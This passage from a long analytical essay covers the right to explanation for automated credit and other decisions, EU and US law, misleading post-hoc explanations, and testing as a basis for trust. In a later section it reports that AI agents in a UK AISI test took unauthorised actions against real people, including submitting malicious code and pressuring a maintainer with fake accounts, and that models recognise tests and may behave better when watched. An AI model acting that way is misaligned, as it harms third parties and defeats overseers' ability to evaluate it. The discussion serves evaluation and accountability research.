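The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming it had already told CK everything it could without revealing a trade secret. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 a federal court found this insufficient. Although the company disclosed nothing more, the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the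 decision declared itself satisfied.

CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert said this included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check all this.

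The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used, however complex the calculation. A formula or a description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

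This is sensible if the aim is for CK to understand the decision. The expert wanted her to be able to verify the explanation, which takes more information than most people could read. The Court gave part of the checking to public bodies. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

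The bank in the running example might reply that its decisions are not automated because a loan officer signs them. The Court had limited this defence in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, where it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. That case concerned a score from an outside company, and the ruling helps an applicant less if the loan officer really does weigh the score against other evidence.

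Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these mixed decisions. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The organisation must then give that person clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article doesn't mention the model's internals. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

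Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, with no separate postponement for Article 86. But the rules that classify systems such as credit scorers as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect on loan applicants until then. Fraud detectors are exempt from the credit category.

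*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer lobby BEUC, proposes that a person first obtain an explanation under Article 86 and then, if it suggests a breach of the Act, complain to a national market surveillance authority. BEUC also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse to explain. These are proposals for official guidelines, not current law. Complaints also need an authority to receive them, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several member states had still not appointed theirs.

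### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This applies whether or not the lender used AI. The lender can't just write that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

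The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued two circulars about how this applies to newer models. In the first, from 2022, it said that lenders using complex algorithms still have to give specific reasons, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. In the second, on its sample forms, it repeated that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It also said the notices serve several purposes, including preventing discrimination and letting people correct a lender's mistakes.

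CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the agency withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the later circular among the affected documents. The withdrawals removed the agency's explanation of the duty but not the duty itself, which comes from the Act and the regulation.

The duty is less demanding than it may sound. Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful. A lender that uses a scoring system may also choose how to select the reasons. It can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 90 and she scored 60:

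| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 20 | 35 | **15** | 40 | 20 |
| Debts | 25 | 35 | 10 | 50 | **25** |
| Time in job | 15 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 10 |

The main reason is late payments in one comparison and debts in the other, although the scorecard is the same. The letter can list all three factors, but if there were several dozen, the choice of comparison could determine which four she sees. SHAP depends on a similar choice of baseline, but the scorecard is a simple sum that anyone can follow.

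Recent changes have also reduced what an American applicant can do with the reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes a rule, effective from 21 July 2026, that removes the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to. An applicant may now learn that a factor counted against her, and even show that it mostly affects people of her ethnicity, without having a claim under Regulation B on that basis.

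Some states are writing their own rules. Colorado repealed its AI Act in May 2026 and adopted a narrower law on automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and must usually give companies 60 days to fix curable violations, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The attorney general must also write rules on what companies have to disclose after an unfavourable decision.

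France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 comes closest of any law to requiring disclosure of an algorithm's inner workings. A public body that uses an algorithm in a decision about someone must, on request, disclose the data, the parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting in that person's case. The act covers decisions that a human made with the software's help, but not decisions by private banks.

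| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can learn | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Automated decisions with serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Harmful decisions that use listed high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | In force, but the high-risk rules for credit scoring start in December 2027 |
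| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit | The specific principal reasons | In force, but without the circular on complex algorithms |
| French Digital Republic Act | Public bodies' decisions that use algorithms | The data, parameters and, where appropriate, weighting | In force |

### What happens when people use these rights

It is hard to find good figures on how often people use these rights and how often a decision changes as a result. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, which tend to be those someone had the money and patience to pursue.

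CK's case is discouraging. She won a final judgment in October 2019, but it got her no further information, and she was still in court in February 2025, when the Court of Justice ruled and sent the dispute back to Vienna. Few people would spend more than five years in court over a €10 phone contract, although later applicants can rely on the precedent.

Drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, had more success. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that they used their rights of access to defend themselves as workers, and that in 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered the companies to disclose more. The drivers worked under the same software and could pursue the matter together, whereas a bank's refused applicants don't usually know one another.

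A right that looks strong on paper can still reach very few of the people it is for, because they have to get through several stages. Let *u* be the share of wrongly refused people who ask for an explanation, *e* the share of those who receive one they can use, *c* the share of those who then challenge the decision and *s* the share of challenges that succeed. The share who obtain a remedy is

$$R=u\times e\times c\times s$$

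If one in ten people asks for an explanation, half of those get a usable answer, half of those challenge the decision and 40 per cent of the challenges succeed, then *R*, the share who obtain a remedy, is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but BEUC's proposal for automatic explanations matters because, if everyone received one and the other shares stayed the same, *R* would rise to 10 per cent. A more sophisticated explanation method can improve only some of these shares, and it cannot help people who never ask.

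European legislators may soon make access requests harder. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in a package separate from the AI Act amendments already adopted. One change would let organisations refuse an access request if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer could try to use this against drivers who want their data for a labour dispute. A European Trade Union Institute study, reported by Turki, concludes that the package would weaken all EU workers' data protection rights.

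The member states then agreed their own position on 21 October. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that it would let an organisation treat a request as excessive if the organisation can show "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many similar requests purely to cause harm. That would not describe most drivers. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a plan to weaken Article 22 had disappeared from an early draft of the member states' compromise. None of this was law by late October, when The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) noted that the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position.

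### When the institution chooses the explanation

Even an applicant who gets a prompt explanation from a bank has to consider that the bank wrote it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between settings where everyone wants the truth about a model and settings where the parties have opposing interests. An engineer debugging the bank's model has no reason to mislead herself. But when the bank explains a refusal to an applicant, an unflattering explanation could cost it money or lead to a lawsuit, and the bank chooses the explanation method, its settings and how to present the result.

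Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction, and nobody can say which is correct, so the bank can, without lying, pick the one whose reasons suit it best. Bordt and colleagues argue that this ambiguity makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for achieving the aims of transparency laws.

Suppose the employment gap is an embarrassing reason, because many of the applicants with gaps were on parental leave. If each of *k* defensible methods has a chance *r* of listing the gap among the main reasons, and the methods err independently, the chance that at least one of them leaves it out is

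$$1-r^k$$

If six methods each list the gap 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one omits it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. Real methods share some of their errors, which would lower this figure, but the bank can also vary each method's settings, which gives it more results to choose from. A bank that can see all the results before it chooses may therefore be able to omit the gap quite often, even though each method would usually reveal it.

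CK's case shows how misleading an institution's account can be. According to the Vienna court, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good, although the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month. The judgment does not establish that anyone intended to deceive her. Intent made little difference to CK, because she could not check what the company told her.

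Developers can also deliberately make explanations misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race or sex on real records but not on the artificial variations that LIME and SHAP test. The explanations largely reflected the non-discriminatory behaviour and often attributed the models' decisions to an irrelevant feature.

A simple summary of a whole model can mislead in a similar way. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "fairwashing" for presenting an unfair model through a simpler one that looks fairer. They showed that the simpler model can agree with the original on most decisions, so a summary with high overall agreement may still hide discrimination. In a 2020 experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, people with legal knowledge were much more willing to trust a bail model that used race and gender after seeing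 explanations that left these out and cited related, more acceptable features.

These experiments show what a dishonest institution could do, but they don't show that banks do it. Deliberate rigging would take effort, leave evidence in the code and expose the bank to serious penalties if an employee reported it. Choosing a convenient method takes less effort and is much easier to defend, so it is probably the more common risk.

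### Limits on the institution's choice

A regulator could require every lender to use the same explanation method with the same settings. For a scorecard like the one above, the regulator would only have to specify the comparison group. Lenders could then no longer pick the most convenient result from several methods, and applicants could compare letters from different lenders. But if the required method had a flaw, every lender's letters would share it. A lender could also design its model to fool the method, as Slack's team did. A common standard therefore works best for simple models, where it only has to specify how to rank the reasons.

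Another option is to give auditors access to the model. They could rerun the refused application and test whether the stated reasons hold, using both real and artificial records. The GDPR already entitles supervisory authorities to all the information they need for their work. Auditors would also need secure logs to confirm that they were inspecting the model that made the decision. Bordt and colleagues point out that someone who can test the model directly has much less need for the bank's explanation. Access would make the bank more accountable, but mainly because auditors could test the model.

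Counterfactual reasons are harder to fake, because an auditor can check each one by rerunning the model. A true reason can still be selective, however. Suppose the applicant was 30 points short and any of these changes would have supplied them:

- two fewer late payments
- €3,000 less debt
- no gap in employment

All three statements are accurate, but she would learn only from the last one that the bank had counted parental leave against her. If the bank picks one, it will probably mention the debt.

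The applicant could instead choose the question, such as what the result would have been without the gap, and the bank would have to run the model and tell her. This takes the choice away from the bank, which has the most to hide, and uses her knowledge of which entries are wrong or unfair. Banks could reasonably limit the number of questions, since enough answers would let a competitor copy the model or an applicant work out how to game it. Allowing only a few questions per refusal, with an auditor checking a sample of the answers, would reduce both risks.

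### Whether people have a right to an explanation

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a moral claim to explanation. Such a claim can be sound even if the legal right based on it is badly designed or useless in practice. She bases the claim on "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to further them within an institution. People depend on banks, employers and public offices whose rules they did not write. They need to know those rules to plan ahead, and they can hold someone responsible afterwards only if they know how the institution applied the rules to them and what is supposed to justify the rules.

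Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No Right to an Explanation* that, in most cases, people have no right to most kinds of explanation. Someone might take this view because a right imposes a duty on others, and the burden of explaining every automated decision could far outweigh the benefit. People's interests might also be better protected if a regulator tested the system or an independent office reviewed refusals. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made a practical version of this point in 2017, when they observed that people harmed by an algorithm mostly want someone to do something about it, and that an explanation may only give them more work.

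Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that demands for transparency often hold AI to a higher standard than people. A loan officer, for example, can't describe the brain activity that led her to refuse someone, and her stated reasons may be a rationalisation. Zerilli and colleagues think an explanation of a machine's decision should be like the reasons people give one another, and need not include a full account of the mechanism.

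This is a good argument against a right to see the internals, but a weak one against a right to reasons. Institutions already expect loan officers to give reasons that a superior can examine, and courts expect the same of judges. Applicants still have an interest in hearing the reasons when software makes the decision.

*Accuracy is not all you need!*, a 2026 paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, argues from both outcomes and procedure. The argument from outcomes is that explanations lead to better decisions, so it depends on evidence. The experiments on doctors and other users give it little support, but they did not test whether applicants could correct their files. A bank may find that its model is 95 per cent accurate on past records without knowing that some of those records belong to the wrong person. People who see what the bank holds about them can point out such errors. Even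 so, if investigating every refusal a second time caught more mistakes at the same cost, the argument from outcomes would be a reason to investigate instead.

On the procedural argument, an institution owes people reasons even when its decision is correct, so showing that another method gets better results does not refute the argument. But anyone who makes it has to explain what counts as a reason. A bank might truthfully tell a loan applicant that people with records like hers default three times as often as other customers. She can then ask who those people are, whether the record is hers and why the bank should judge her by what they did. If the bank tells her only that its model has been accurate in the past, she doesn't know what she would have to show to be treated differently.

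Neither kind of argument entitles the applicant to the model's parameters. Vredenburgh's argument supports access to the bank's rules, the facts it used, how they affected the result and its justification for using them. The bank can supply the rules from its own documents and establish the effect of a particular fact by rerunning the model. An investigator who suspects that the bank is hiding something might also have good reason to examine the model's internals to check the bank's reasons, but the applicant would not need to read the internals.

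If nobody at the bank can reliably establish why a model reaches its decisions, those who accept a right to reasons would have to conclude that the bank should not use it for this decision, however much technical information the bank publishes. That is close to Rudin's position on high-stakes decisions. In lending, simple models have performed about as well as black boxes on the small datasets described earlier, so a bank would find it difficult to argue that such a restriction sacrifices too much accuracy.

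## Testing and institutions as grounds for trust without explanation

The bank might reply that perhaps nobody needs to know how its model works if the model has predicted defaults accurately for years and an independent body has checked the record. People already trust many things on those terms, including many medicines.

### Medicines that worked before anyone could explain them

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before researchers understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain why it works. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) has been used for more than a century and is still only partly understood. According to *Paracetamol and Caffeine Combination in Pain Management*, a 2025 review, it lowers fever by blocking an enzyme in the brain, but researchers still disagree about how it relieves pain. One possible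 explanation is that the brain converts the drug into a substance that activates a receptor involved in pain.

Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, extends this reasoning to AI in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). He says doctors routinely prescribe about 4,900 drugs without fully knowing how most of them work, because randomised trials have convinced them the drugs help. For many medical AI models, he thinks, "judicious testing should be enough".

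A randomised trial is good evidence because it doesn't depend on a theory of why a treatment works. Researchers assign patients to the drug or a placebo by chance, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. Theories are much less reliable. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this made cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials proved them wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers had reason to expect them to work. A convincing explanation can do harm if people accept it in place of a trial.

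Acetaminophen (paracetamol) also shows why long use is no substitute for testing. *Paracetamol* (Nicolas, Leoni and colleagues, 2026) reviews how doctors came to regard it as an effective and very safe treatment for most kinds of pain, often on the basis of tradition or studies of other conditions. The evidence supports its use for fever and acute pain in general. But in large trials it had little or no benefit for acute low back pain or osteoarthritis, and doctors still commonly prescribe it for both. Overdoses also turned out to be a leading cause of acute liver failure.

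Billions of doses had not revealed the problem, partly because back pain often goes away by itself, so a patient who takes a pill and recovers can't tell whether the pill helped. A bank that defends its model by pointing to years of use without complaints has much the same kind of evidence as doctors had before the trials.

### Reliability as a reason to believe

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) turn the medical practice into a theory of when people may believe a black box. They first argue that explanations don't solve the problem. A heat map, for example, comes from a second program, which would itself need explaining because the doctor has no more reason to believe it than the first.

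Their alternative is *computational reliabilism*. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a program calculates chemotherapy doses, staff can be justified in trusting its figure for one patient because the program is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma take over four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

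- comparisons of the program's output with known solutions and experimental data
- checks on whether a result reflects the core of the model or only a simplification in it
- the record of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts in the subject

They would add transparency as a fifth. It can contribute to the case for a system's reliability, but it can't establish reliability alone.

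This evidence always concerns a system in a particular setting. Durán and Jongsma mention that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen. A bank that buys a model with an excellent record in another country can't assume that the record will hold for its own customers.

A reliable prediction also doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that detects a raised risk of serious infection in a premature baby. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the prediction and still disagree about treatment. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) focus on this gap between justified belief and justified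 action, and still see reasons for fear. The gap is wide in lending. A model may be right that people with breaks in employment default more often, but its accuracy doesn't determine whether the bank should count parental leave against them.

### Whether people meet the same standard

Defenders of black boxes also ask how much the applicant would have learned from a human decision-maker. Zerilli and colleagues' *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) sets out in full the argument mentioned earlier that AI faces a higher standard than people, whose stated reasons may be rationalisations. In one experiment, people chose the best of several pairs of stockings and cited the colour, texture or feel, although the pairs were identical. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then search the precedents for support. A loan officer may warm to a well-groomed applicant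 within seconds and later write only about income.

Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several levels at which one can explain behaviour. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, a neuroscientist might describe her brain, but her friends want to know that she is saving for a house. Dennett called explanation in terms of beliefs and desires the *intentional stance*, and Zerilli's team wants this kind of explanation from software. A stricter rule could keep accurate systems out of medicine and the courts, where people would still make decisions by processes that nobody can inspect.

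In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises and then rejects it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. People may tolerate opacity in a loan officer because they can do little about it, but they can do much more about it in software. An auditor can give a model the same application a thousand times, changing one fact each time, and the model need not remember the previous versions. Nobody can run that test on a loan officer. It is reasonable to demand more transparency where it is easier to achieve. The stakes can also be higher with a model, because a flawed one can make the same mistake at every branch, while a prejudiced officer affects only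 the applications they handle. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend higher standards for algorithms in some situations.

Young (2022) reports psychological research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. This may be why the double standard is popular, but it doesn't show which standard is right. Someone who learns how little the reasons people give reveal could just as well conclude that institutions should check their staff more carefully.

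### Bias in the pattern of decisions

Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, proposed examining many decisions together, whether made by people or machines, because this could reveal a bias that no single decision shows. In a talk covered by Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, he imagined being refused a loan for lack of collateral. That might be the true reason, or the decision-maker might have disliked the colour of his skin, and he couldn't tell which from the explanation. Norvig still thought it was good to have explanations, but not to rely on them alone.

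An auditor might compare a bank's decisions on 1,000 applicants from each of two ethnic groups, matched for income, debts and payment record, and find that it refused 200 in the first group and 260 in the second. If ethnicity made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in only about one such audit in 700. The auditor needs only the applications and decisions, not the model. The sample has to be large, though. If the bank refused 10 of 50 people in the first group and 13 of 50 in the second, the percentages would be the same, but chance could easily explain the gap.

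Researchers are starting to do this outside the laboratory. In May 2026, Stanford HAI published an article by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues on what it called the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in actual use. The study found that these tools can produce racial bias.

An outcome audit depends on which applicants the auditor treats as comparable. Matching people by postcode, for example, would hide any bias that works through postcodes. An audit that finds a gap also doesn't identify the cause, which the bank's engineers have to find before they can fix the gap.

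A bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its record of accuracy covers only the loans it made. A model could be right about 95 per cent of approved applicants and wrong about most of the people it turned away. To find out, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of applicants the model would reject. This is the closest equivalent to a drug trial, but the bank would lose money whenever the model was right. Shah is content with testing for many medical models, but he thinks the law should require causal explanations when software automatically denies people loans, bail, housing or job interviews.

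### How many clean tests are enough

Even where people can observe the outcomes, they need a surprisingly large number of tests to establish that failures are rare. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

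$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 |

These numbers apply only if the tests produce no failures. With one failure, it takes about 47,000 tests to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and with two it takes about 63,000. Even that rate may not be good enough, because a system that handled a million cases a day would make 100 mistakes daily.

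Short records are weak evidence by comparison. Shah says a doctor deciding whether to call a dying patient's family only needs to know that the model was right nine of the last ten times. But a model that is right 61 per cent of the time would get at least nine out of ten right about 5 per cent of the time. Turning off a monitor would require stronger evidence than that, though calling the family may not.

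Testing can also be slow. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer, 30,000 tests take 5,000 hours, or about three months for a team of ten. Computers can mark some answers much faster, but only if someone has already determined the right answer.

The tests must also be independent. A company might write 300 loan applications and have software produce 100 variations of each. If the model handles all the variations of an application the same way, the company has effectively run only 300 tests, so the upper bound is 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000.

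Most importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of case tested. Suppose that 99 per cent of a system's future cases resemble the tests and 1 per cent do not. The tests show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the familiar cases, but they say nothing about the others, and it might fail on all of them. The most that anyone could then conclude about the overall failure rate is

$$0.99\times 0.0001+0.01\times 1\approx 0.0101$$

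or about 1 in 100. Running another million familiar tests would hardly change this figure.

### Changed conditions and rare disasters

Using a model can itself create unfamiliar conditions. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a famous example in 2015, in which models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die learned from patient records that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them.

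Testing might miss the danger. Suppose that 10 per cent of ordinary pneumonia patients die, compared with 5 per cent of those who also have asthma and go to intensive care. Without intensive care, 20 per cent of the asthma patients would die. A model that predicts 5 per cent for them will match the old records perfectly, and it will match new records too as long as doctors keep treating asthma patients as before, so no number of tests on existing records would reveal the problem. But if a hospital starts using the model to decide which low-risk patients to send home, deaths among the asthma patients it sends home will rise from 5 in 100 to 20 in 100.

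A defender of black boxes can fairly reply that the model correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needed care. On this view, regulators should approve a model for one specific purpose, as they approve a drug for specific conditions, and require a trial of that use. A trial would expose the problem, but patients might die in the process. A doctor who could read the rule "asthma lowers risk" might notice the problem in a minute. For this reason, Caruana's team preferred a transparent model whose weight for asthma they could correct.

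Inspecting a model does not guarantee that people will catch its flaws, either. In the University of Michigan experiment described earlier, clinicians followed biased models even though heat maps showed that the models relied on the wrong features. But those clinicians had to infer the problem from images while diagnosing patients, whereas a developer who reviews a model's rules before release has more time and clearer evidence.

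Some harms are too slow or too rare for tests to catch. Doctors widely used phenacetin, a painkiller related to acetaminophen, for decades before recognising that long use could damage the kidneys and cause cancer. With AI, the greatest worry is a failure so harmful that even one is unacceptable. Ruling out a disaster that happens once in ten million uses would take about 30 million tests without a failure, and the testers would have to reproduce the unusual circumstances in which it happens.

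A drug such as acetaminophen is the same molecule today that researchers tested decades ago, whereas developers now replace leading language models every few months. Some evidence about one version probably applies to the next, but nobody can tell how much without testing the new one. A bank may wait two years to see whether borrowers repay their loans, and by then the model it used to approve them could be several versions out of date.

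### Models that recognise a test

Testing some language models also differs from a drug trial because the models can often detect when someone is testing them, and they may behave differently as a result. This matters more for the AI agents that companies now allow to write software and use other computer systems than for a loan scorecard, which can't detect a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered the problem while investigating an accident of its own. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability. AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute had given them access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters to see what they could do.

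In October, AISI published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had attacked a real software project. The model had submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The researchers replayed the scenario with several models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

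This result could mean that the newer models are less willing to attack, or that they are better at noticing when someone is watching. We can't tell which from the attack rate alone. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less. This is some evidence against the idea that it attacked only because it thought the target was imaginary, although it may not have believed what it was told.

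The same doubt affects reassuring results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging research. That is good news if the models would behave the same way in real use, but a model that recognised the test could have produced the same result.

The testing formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those, but otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Only the other tests provide any information, so the upper bound becomes

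$$p\approx\frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

If the model recognises 90 per cent of 30,000 tests, only the other 3,000 provide evidence about its behaviour outside tests, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, even a perfect score provides no such evidence. The testers also don't know *r*, the share of tests the model recognises. They can count how often it writes that it suspects a test, but it may suspect one without writing so.

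This is a strong new reason to examine models' internals. Methods like the one that revealed unspoken test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, described earlier, could help testers estimate *r*. Testers can also weaken the internal signal associated with being tested and repeat the test. If the model then misbehaves more often, its good score depended partly on recognising the test. This requires much less than a complete explanation of the model, which interpretability researchers can't yet provide. But the measurement has to be reliable, and weakening the signal may change other parts of the model's behaviour.

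Testers could instead make tests harder for models to recognise, for example by using records of real work. Companies can also monitor models after release, when there is no test to recognise. Both would help, but monitoring can find failures only after they happen, and old records contain few of the rare and dangerous situations that testers most want to study. Inspecting a model's internals is therefore most useful for the failures that are hardest to rule out by ordinary testing.

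### Authorities that can inspect and enforce

Few members of the public could run any of these checks, and many don't know when AI is affecting them. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that it makes little sense to expect people to judge each system for themselves. A person may choose whether to use a particular app, but can't opt out of the AI that banks, employers and public offices use. Knowles and Richards think public trust should depend on institutions, as it does in medicine. Patients rely on a system that trains doctors, sets rules for them and can stop bad ones from practising, rather than testing each doctor's knowledge of anatomy themselves.

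For AI, such a system would need three things, which Knowles and Richards take from the sociologist Anthony Giddens: a shared language, so that auditors know what evidence counts as proof of fairness; accepted rules, with visible penalties for breaking them; and people with the power to inspect systems and enforce the rules. Companies would document how they built and tested their models, and auditors would examine the documents. Over time, decisions about particular systems would form something like case law.

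Knowles and Richards suggest that public explanations of how AI works could reduce trust by implying that people have to protect themselves. They did not test this theoretical argument in an experiment. The studies of individual users described earlier found that explanations raised trust slightly on average, but those studies measured trust in a particular system, not in AI as a whole.

However, they still hold that nobody should use an AI system to make decisions unless its makers can explain to the relevant experts how it reaches them. Under their proposal, the makers would explain the system to auditors rather than to the public. This standard is harder to meet than testing alone, and many of today's large models might fail it.

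Afroogh and colleagues are more willing to accept black boxes. They propose that experts verify what a system does without having to explain its internals to users. They compare this to a patient who doesn't understand a prescribed drug but trusts the doctor and pharmacist. Their plan includes standard tests for each field, expert panels to review the results, certificates that record how well a system performed and under what conditions, and logs that let auditors check its predictions later. They would still have scientists study the internals, but to learn about the models rather than to reassure users.

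The plan combines two kinds of checking that have different weaknesses. If a doctor verifies each recommendation, patients depend on the doctor to notice errors, which people working with AI often fail to do. If a panel certifies the system in advance, the certification is subject to the problems of sample size, changed conditions and test recognition. The prescription analogy also takes regulation for granted. Patients can trust a pharmacist because regulators have required trials, licensed the people involved and withdrawn drugs that proved dangerous.

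AI has only parts of such a system in December 2026. Governments have expert testers, including AISI, but the United States has avoided a formal licence for new models. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that asks companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the review period fell from 90 days in an earlier version to 30. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the scheme is voluntary, and a classified benchmark determines which models it covers. A secret benchmark can't give the public the visible rules that Knowles and Richards consider necessary, although there are good security reasons for keeping it secret.

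Six companies have since accepted deadlines for outside auditing under a voluntary accord with the White House. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists what they agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
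| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and keep them from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These commitments could give auditors access that outsiders have lacked, but each company will choose its own auditor and will have until a month after the auditor's appointment to put its standards in place. The published milestones also set no penalty for a company that fails an audit. They don't mention access to the models' internals, which auditors would need in order to check whether a model had recognised their tests.

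## The argument that the public will stop caring how AI works inside

If auditors inspected AI systems on the public's behalf, most people would have less reason to ask about the internals themselves. Some writers and engineers think that the demand for explanations is temporary anyway. None of them sets out the whole argument, but their views combine into this one:

1. People ask how an AI system works inside mainly because they lack evidence that it is reliable.
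2. Using the system gives them that evidence.
3. Institutions take over whatever checking is still necessary.
4. Explanations cost money, and customers would rather pay for performance.
5. The public's demand for explanations will therefore fall.

### Who holds each premise

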